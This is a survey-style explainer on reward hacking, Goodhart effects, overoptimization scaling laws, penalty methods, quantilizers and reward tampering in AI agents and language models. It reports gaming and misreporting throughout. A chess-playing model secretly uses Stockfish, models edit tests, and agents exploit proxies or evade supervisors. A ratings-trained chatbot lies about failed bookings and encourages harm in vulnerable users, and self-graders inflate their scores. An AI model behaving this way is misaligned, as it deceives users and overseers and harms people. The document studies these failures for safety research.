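Instructions given at the time of use can be as ambiguous as a reward. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues reported in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* that some models often hacked the game when told to beat a chess engine, and chess has since become a standard example. Hoang (2026) repeated a later version of this test with OpenAI's model Astra in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. The prompt stated that the model was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The model could access Stockfish, a strong chess program.

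Astra won 19 of the 20 games and drew the other. It used Stockfish in all of them and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then linked the word "ability" to a definition that required the judgements and decisions to come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention chess programs. Astra did not use Stockfish in the next five games and lost them all.

Hoang also looked for the shortest change that worked, trying 41 versions of the prompt three times each and testing the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Defining ability as "your own knowledge" left it at three in ten.

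Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one. For a model trained to use tools, the phrase "your ability" could reasonably include the available tools. Anthropic similarly notes on its Alignment Science blog that a model that fails to recognize harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and proceeds.

The experiment shows that Astra usually follows the rule when the prompt makes it clear, but not that Astra misunderstood the original prompt. The model might have guessed what the evaluator wanted and used the engine anyway because nothing forbade it. Astra didn't mention the engine, which is consistent with that explanation, but it may also have seen nothing unusual to report.

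Whether Astra cheated depends on what it understood. But if the evaluator wanted it to play chess unaided, a win with Stockfish is specification gaming even if Astra made an honest mistake, because the test did not measure what the evaluator wanted. The evidence of cheating is much stronger when a model edits tests after being told not to, as some did in ImpossibleBench. Even there, some cases were unclear. Claude Opus 4.1 once gave priority to an outdated setting that it was supposed to replace, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

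Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objects that a clearer prompt is a poor remedy in practice. Hoang could try 41 wordings and see which one worked, but someone giving a model a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

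## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect reward

Agents trained on an imperfect reward often get better at the intended task for a while, then get worse if training continues. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Papers on the subject usually compare the proxy reward with the intended reward, which they call the *true reward*.

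### When a proxy is safe to maximize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a higher proxy return can never mean a lower true return. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

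In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true returns are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, because when it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, counting the kitchen can at most make their true returns equal.

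But this second proxy is safe only if the robot's choices are deterministic. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, so its proxy and true returns are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9.

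The same thing happens in every environment, because a policy's expected return is linear in its discounted visits to each state-action pair. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are these discounted visit counts, each reward function has one direction in which its return rises fastest. If a policy gives every action some probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its point in any direction the environment allows. When the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small move raises one return and lowers the other.

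Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, there are only two exceptions: either the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Considering only policies that nearly maximize the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, adds no exceptions, because both sets still contain policies that can be varied slightly in every direction.

Restricting the policies to a finite set does help. If at least two policies in the set differ in their visit counts, every true reward has a safe proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. The proof constructs this proxy by gradually rotating the direction of the true reward until two policies tie, and stopping before the ranking of any pair reverses.

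This definition of safety is very strict, because two rewards count as hackable even if they disagree only about policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it doesn't matter that the dishwashing reward ranks such a policy too low. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the true return falls in practice.

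### Why the true return rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how optimising a proxy reward affects the true return, using small simulated environments and randomly generated pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure shows that the effect is common, but it doesn't predict how often the effect occurs in real tasks, because designers don't choose proxies at random.

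Their explanation again represents policies as points. The possible points form a region with flat sides, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first this usually raises the true return too. When training reaches the edge of the region, it has to turn and follow the edge, which may lower the true return.

For example, suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between tidying the living room and tidying the cupboards. An hour in the living room is worth 3 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, while an hour on the cupboards is worth 2 under both. Training at first adds time to both tasks, in the ratio 3 to 2, until the robot spends 6 hours on the living room and 4 on the cupboards, for a proxy return of 26 and a true return of 14. No hours are left, so the robot can raise the proxy return only by moving time from the cupboards to the living room.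 Each hour it moves adds 1 to the proxy return and takes 1 from the true return. Training ends with all ten hours in the living room, a proxy return of 30 and a true return of 10.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an *early stopping* rule that provably avoids the fall in true return. A simple version requires an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. If that angle is at most 30°, no change within 60° of the proxy's direction can lower the true return. In the example, the angle between the rewards is just under 30°, but moving hours between rooms is a change at 79° to the proxy's direction, so the rule stops training at 6 and 4 hours, where the true return is highest.

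This protection can also stop optimisation while the true return is still rising. If the hours were really worth 3 and 1, continuing would have raised the true return from 22 to 30. That reward is also within 30° of the proxy, so a designer who can't tell which reward is the true one has to give up those 8 points. The designer also needs to know a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward without knowing the true reward.

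### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its output the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then optimized language models against the proxies.

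They used two methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model generates n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured the distance from the original model with *KL divergence*. This is the average of log(p/p₀) over the optimized model's responses, where p and p₀ are the probabilities of a response under the optimized and original models. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

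If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses and gives a score of 1.25. The score falls back to zero at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

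Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

The formula also suggests why it helps to keep collecting feedback as an agent changes. Suppose engineers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by βd log k than with a single reward model.

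However, the gold score only stands in for human judgement. The experiments measure the damage from a proxy that imitates the gold labels imperfectly, but not the damage from labels that misrepresent what people want.

Later work mostly supports the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not clearly favour the logarithmic form.

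Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Optimization can be compared to picking the best of n random draws. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n, so the gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. But M preference comparisons contain only enough information to find the best of a limited number of responses, so the KL limit should grow with log M. A lower limit wastes data, and a higher one risks over-optimization.

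The returns from more data are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold score, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores for the smallest proxy. Using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than for the square root. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer working with real users cannot do.

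### When a KL penalty fails

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, to keep the model close to behaviour that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The result depends on whether X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

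Suppose the original model produces a response whose proxy reward has an error above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 1,000, this is one in a billion. A new policy could give such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, giving such a response once in every 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, and its true reward may be no higher than the original model's.

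This doesn't work with a light-tailed error. If the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same two policies have KL divergences of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward.

Samples from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could easily exploit. These results offer limited reassurance, because Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, later found gibberish that a leading reward model scored above answers from GPT-5. It is also doubtful that a reward model's errors are independent of how good the responses are. Gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa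 and colleagues suspect that they fell because responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but a cap can misrepresent the task. For example, a trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both were past the cap.

### Penalizing unusual states

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still be dangerous to maximize. Suppose it overrates one kind of response by 1,000 points, and the original model gives that kind of response once in every 100,000 responses. The reward model's average error is only 0.01 on the original model's responses, but it rises to 1,000 for a policy that always gives the overrated kind. A low training error therefore puts no useful limit on *regret*, the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible.

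*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this problem into its definition of a proxy. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. Unlike the definition of a hackable pair, this one sets a threshold for harm, the base policy's true return, and excludes proxies that don't correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy.

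They then prove a lower limit on the improvement in true return:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the two policies' visits to state-action pairs differ. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the new policy's share of visits to a pair divided by the base policy's share, minus 1.

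Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.6. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (1.6 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 9, this lower bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training.

Unlike the usual KL penalty, the χ² penalty compares the states an agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also rises much faster for unusual behaviour. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the ratio in χ² is 1,000, while the logarithm in the KL divergence is 6.9.

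The table gives the true returns in four simulations. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

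Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes, and the penalty on visits did better in all four cases. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing visits is the same as comparing actions, and the χ² penalty scored only slightly higher than the KL penalty, 16.94 to 16.81.

These results use the best penalty strength for each case, which a designer who cannot observe the true return would have to guess. Avoiding hacking also doesn't ensure that a policy does the task well. A pandemic policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, far better than any penalized policy. The penalty discourages good innovations as well as bad ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops another training method from the same definition.

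### Choosing at random from the best options

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimization, called a *quantilizer*. It ranks options by proxy score and picks at random from the top share q, rather than taking the highest-scoring one. A base distribution determines how common each option is. With q = 1%, an agent could sample 1,000 plans from a human-like distribution, keep the ten with the highest scores and choose one of them at random.

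A quantilizer limits the harm from errors in the proxy, however large they are, because it makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If one plan in a million from that distribution is disastrous, a 1% quantilizer (q = 0.01) picks a disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000.

Quantilizing limits usefulness as well as harm. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a pick from the top 1% averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, even if much better plans exist. Sampling from a smaller top fraction raises the average score but weakens the protection. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions, since an agent that quantilizes three decisions separately at 1% can make a disastrous combination 100³, or a million, times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The base distribution also has to be fairly safe to begin with.

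Kwa and colleagues studied a similar rule that accepts anything with a proxy score above a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to that of the base distribution, because the rule is then selecting only for error.

### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how an agent's capabilities affect reward hacking. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment and for the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned lower true rewards, and with four of those five, their behaviour changed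 abruptly.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled self-driving cars joining a highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the agent was trained on a proxy, average speed. Agents with small networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed even though the stopped cars made no progress. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this behaviour.

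A positive correlation between the two rewards did not prevent hacking. Pan and colleagues found such a correlation in most of the cases they examined, even in the behaviour of the trained agents. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

Greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, larger agents trained on one of the proxies scored higher on both that proxy and the true reward. The insulin result also depends on which reward you treat as the true one. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost to the patient as the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse.

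Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size in language models. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. But they compared only two sizes, and both models started from human demonstrations, so this is too little evidence to conclude that larger language models are no better at exploiting a reward.

Çağatan and Zhao tested newer language models on several small games besides Tomato Watering, again with a hidden score for the real task. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one tile. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a tile with a penalty, but the agent's observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. All four models they tested took the short route whether or not the supervisor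 was present.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in these two games. Before training, the models scored poorly on both measures, with no comparable gap between them. Afterwards, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race and a hidden score near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Some of the smaller models had a larger gap in this game, although the largest runs ended before training had fully converged.

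Finer feedback on individual steps, a longer memory of past moves and prompts that encouraged exploration all failed to remove the problem. A small reward for more random output had no effect, and a large one made the text incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models immediately found an easy source of reward and never tried the intended behaviour.

The Boat Race scores suggest a further reason. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that completed laps without this training, had an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Laps therefore earn only slightly more observed reward than stepping on and off a tile, so a model that has found the easier strategy gains little by switching. Stating the goal in the prompt helped more, and telling another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22 without any training.

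## How an agent can alter its own reward, and why it would gain by it

An over-optimized agent exploits errors in a reward function that stays the same throughout training. An agent with access to its reward process can also change what earns reward.

### From rats to delusion boxes

In the classic example, reported by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, rats pressed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains. The rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. *Wireheading* is now a common name for an AI system manipulating its own reward signal.

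Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered a similar problem in programs that rewrite themselves. His *Gödel Machines* (2007) describes a program that changes any part of its own code once it has proved the change useful. If "useful" meant receiving more reward afterwards, the program could replace its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. According to Everitt and colleagues, Schmidhuber may have been the first to notice this. He proposed that such programs judge future outcomes by their current reward function, an idea developed further in later agent designs.

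*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, the *delusion box*, that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that receives its reward as part of its observations can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls this a precise analogy to the rat's wire.

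The agent does not need to be certain that the box works. Suppose it assigns probability p to the box working and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if the box does not work. The box is therefore the better choice if p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5.

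Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would fabricate the observations that count as success, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. They also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reward-maximizing agent in that world behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact, since only losing its code can interrupt the maximum reward.

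Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey distinguished between agents that learn to predict a reward signal and agents he called observation-utility maximizers. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, an observation-utility maximizer evaluates outcomes with an estimated utility function, so it does not treat the source of its rewards as a black box whose output it should maximize.

### A reward function that can change

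Everitt and colleagues turned these ideas into a general model. They write a reward function as R(S; Θ), where S is the state and Θ is a set of parameters that determines what earns reward. For example, Θ could be the weights of a reward model. The intended reward function has parameters Θ∗, and the implemented one has parameters Θₜ at time t:

- Observed reward: R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- Intended reward: R(Sₜ; Θ∗)

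In an ordinary MDP, the reward function's parameters are fixed, whereas in this model the next parameters, Θₜ₊₁, depend on the current ones, the intended ones, the state and the agent's action. They depend on the intended parameters because a user who knows what they want may correct the reward function, and on the agent's action because the agent may help or hinder that correction, or change the parameters directly.

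An agent can influence its reward function without tampering with it. For example, a robot that asks its owner for feedback influences its reward function in a way that the owner would welcome. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the user has certain conditions in mind under which the implemented reward function should come to match the intended one. Typically, one condition is that the agent does not interfere with the source code or the feedback. The agent tampers with the reward function if it breaks one of these conditions to influence that function.

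### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams* to find where an agent could gain by tampering. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximizes, and circles everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

An *instrumental goal* is something that the agent can bring about and that raises its reward. Both conditions are visible in the diagram. The agent can affect a variable only if arrows lead to it from one of the agent's decisions, and the variable can affect the reward only if arrows lead from it to a reward. So an instrumental goal has to lie on a path from a decision to a reward. With a changeable reward function, the agent's first action, A₁, has two paths to the next reward, R₂:

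- A₁ → S₂ → R₂
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The user wants the agent to raise its reward through S₂, by changing the world. The agent can also raise it through Θ₂, by changing how the reward function scores the world. An agent that maximizes observed reward will use whichever path yields more.

Some variables affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to get better information from it. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens to see where it is going. If its reward also depends directly on the camera image, the robot may gain by falsifying the image.

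A diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but not that one is present. If no path runs from A₁ through Θ₂ to a reward, the agent can't gain by changing Θ₂, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. But an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. For instance, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the path through Θ₂ still exists, but no change to Θ₂ would raise the reward.

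Showing that tampering increases an agent's total reward requires some knowledge of the rewards. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a simple sufficient condition. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action that yields a reward of 1 is always available, and no honest action yields more than 0.8 on average. An agent that tampers at every step gets 1 each time, while an agent that acts honestly now gets at most 0.8 on average for this step and at most 1 for each later one. Acting honestly now therefore reduces its expected total reward by at least 0.2, whatever the discount rate. This condition is strong, because real tampering usually takes time and may fail.

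### Reward tiles in the rocks-and-diamonds world

Everitt and colleagues extend the rocks-and-diamonds board to include a reward function that the agent can reach. The board has one diamond, two rocks and the goal area. Two special tiles hold the reward parameters, and at each step the observed reward is

Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

When the agent stands on a parameter's tile, the parameter switches between −1 and +1. When the agent visits another tile, which represents the user, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start the parameters are reversed, so the agent gets a reward for rocks and a penalty for diamonds. The user expects the agent to visit the user tile and stay off the parameter tiles.

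The table shows the reward per step once the objects are in place.

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

The agent in the last row rewrites its reward function, which is the best policy for maximizing observed reward. The agent in the middle row never touches a parameter tile but still tampers by evading the feedback that would have corrected its reward function. It earns even less intended reward than the agent in the last row.

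Whether tampering is worthwhile also depends on how much time the agent has. Suppose an honest agent delivers the diamond at step 6, while a tampering agent needs until step 12 to set up its tampering and earns nothing before then (these timings are invented). In a 10-step episode, the honest agent earns 5 and the tampering agent earns 0. In 14 steps both earn 9, and in 20 steps the tampering agent earns 27 and the honest agent earns 15. A designer who tested the agent only in short episodes would see no tampering.

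The agent could learn by trial and error that episodes in which it steps on a certain tile tend to end with more reward, even if it does not know that the tiles hold its reward function. Everitt and colleagues note that competence often comes before comprehension, so they make no assumption about how sophisticated an agent must be to exploit such a path.

### Fake diamonds

An agent can also corrupt the reward function's inputs without changing the function itself. In another version of the board, the agent sees only four cells, above and to the right of it. The reward function uses the same view and counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a special tile, the tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible cells. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens.

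An honest agent can deliver the board's only diamond and earn 1 per step. An agent that collects four fake diamonds and then looks at the goal area can earn up to 4 per step, but the intended reward is 0 because the goal area contains no diamond. In the diagram, this agent uses the path A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂, where the new variable Θ₂ᴼ is the relationship between the world and the observation.

In this version, tampering makes it harder for the agent to find its way, because it navigates using the same observations that determine its reward. Once all four cells show fake diamonds, it can't see what is really there, so it has some reason to keep its observations accurate. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent no longer has that reason, because it can cover that camera and still see clearly through its own.

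### Feedback from people who can change

When an agent learns from people's ratings, their preferences are part of its reward function. The traffic system of Krakovna and colleagues fits the model if Θₜ stands for a driver's preferences. Suppose a driver wants to visit the city centre at rush hour and would rate the best possible route 6 out of 10. If the system persuades the driver to go to an out-of-town shopping centre instead, the driver rates the easy journey 9. The system gets the higher rating by changing the driver's preferences, rather than by changing the state of the world through better directions.

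In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the general form of this problem. In their model, a person's *cognitive state* θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how they evaluate each action. The AI system's actions can change this state.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If each step counts at the rating Bob gives it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

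−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Leaving Bob alone earns 0, so influencing him earns more whenever H is more than 2. Over ten steps, influencing him earns 800, although the same steps would score −1,000 under Bob's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

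Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case. But if he were a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by influencing Bob, but it may favour clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and loses his trust later.

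Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives requires that every possible version of the person prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing. In Bob's case, this leaves doing nothing as the only option. Bob's case is also a problem for the model of Everitt and colleagues, because it assumes a single intended reward function, Θ∗. If Bob's preferences before and after the influence conflict, someone has to decide which count. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without having settled this question.

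### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model trains on its users' approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. The conversations covered 28 situations involving therapy, booking tickets, advice about risky choices, and politics. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

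Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

In the most important experiment, only some of the therapy users rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these vulnerable users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

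Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other 2%, who are vulnerable, give the opposite ratings. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 2 = 7.88, and giving each user what they rate highly earns 8. A developer monitoring the average would barely notice the 0.12 increase. But in a conversation with a vulnerable user, encouragement earns 6 points more than good advice, which is a strong training signal.

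In most versions, the model received notes or hints about the user's character. These could be arbitrary. For example, when vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the colours to tell them apart. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

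Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the truth, mostly failed to detect the change. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful had mixed results. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The experiment shows that user ratings can teach targeted manipulation, but it does not measure how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and some of the situations were unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky choice always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real people by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

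Later work has concentrated on sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. For example, if 10% of all answers are sycophantic but 20% of the highest-scoring ones are, training towards the highest-scoring answers will make sycophancy more common. *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew deployed updates that made its models overly flattering, and argues that training for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests.

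Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" instead of feedback tampering. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as a change in values, whereas their model mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had. Their term seems right for the therapy conversations. The false booking confirmations are closer to input tampering, because they gave the user false information without changing how the user judged it.

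### Why someone has to mark the reward function

Closer study of the mathematics can't settle these disagreements. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard MDP. If the state includes the two parameters on the rocks-and-diamonds board, the reward is a fixed function of the state. Stepping on a parameter tile is then an ordinary move that leads to states with higher rewards, so an agent that does this is solving the MDP correctly.

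If the rock tile instead controlled a machine that turns worthless rocks into valuable ones, every state, probability and reward would stay the same, but stepping on the tile would be a clever way to do the task. Stepping on it counts as tampering only if somebody has specified that the tiles represent the reward function and that the agent should leave them alone. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. The influence on him can even seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same.

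What counts as input tampering also depends on what somebody has marked as relevant. A camera with a picture taped over its lens still accurately shows whatever is in front of it, but its image no longer depends on the diamonds, which matter only because of the task.

Africa and Ting found the same difficulty in language models. They trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work, with the grade as the reward. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, a Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95, while its score on an external measure of quality was about 0.05. A model rewarded by that measure instead scored about 0.20 on it.

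A large part of this inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Even when the models' grades for their own summaries didn't affect the reward, they were too high by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when they did.

Africa and Ting call the result wireheading. If the grader is the reward function, the model corrupted it by giving false grades. But one could also describe the implemented reward function as "return whatever number the model writes". In that case, the function worked as written and the model found the best way to score on it, which is specification gaming.

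## Agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a standard agent gains by rewriting its reward function. Engineers can try to guard the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to find a way around most defences. They study agents with different objectives that give them nothing to gain by tampering.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

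Schmidhuber's proposal was that an agent should score predicted futures with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. At time k, the two kinds of agent maximize different sums over the remaining time steps t:

- Standard agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- Current-RF agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

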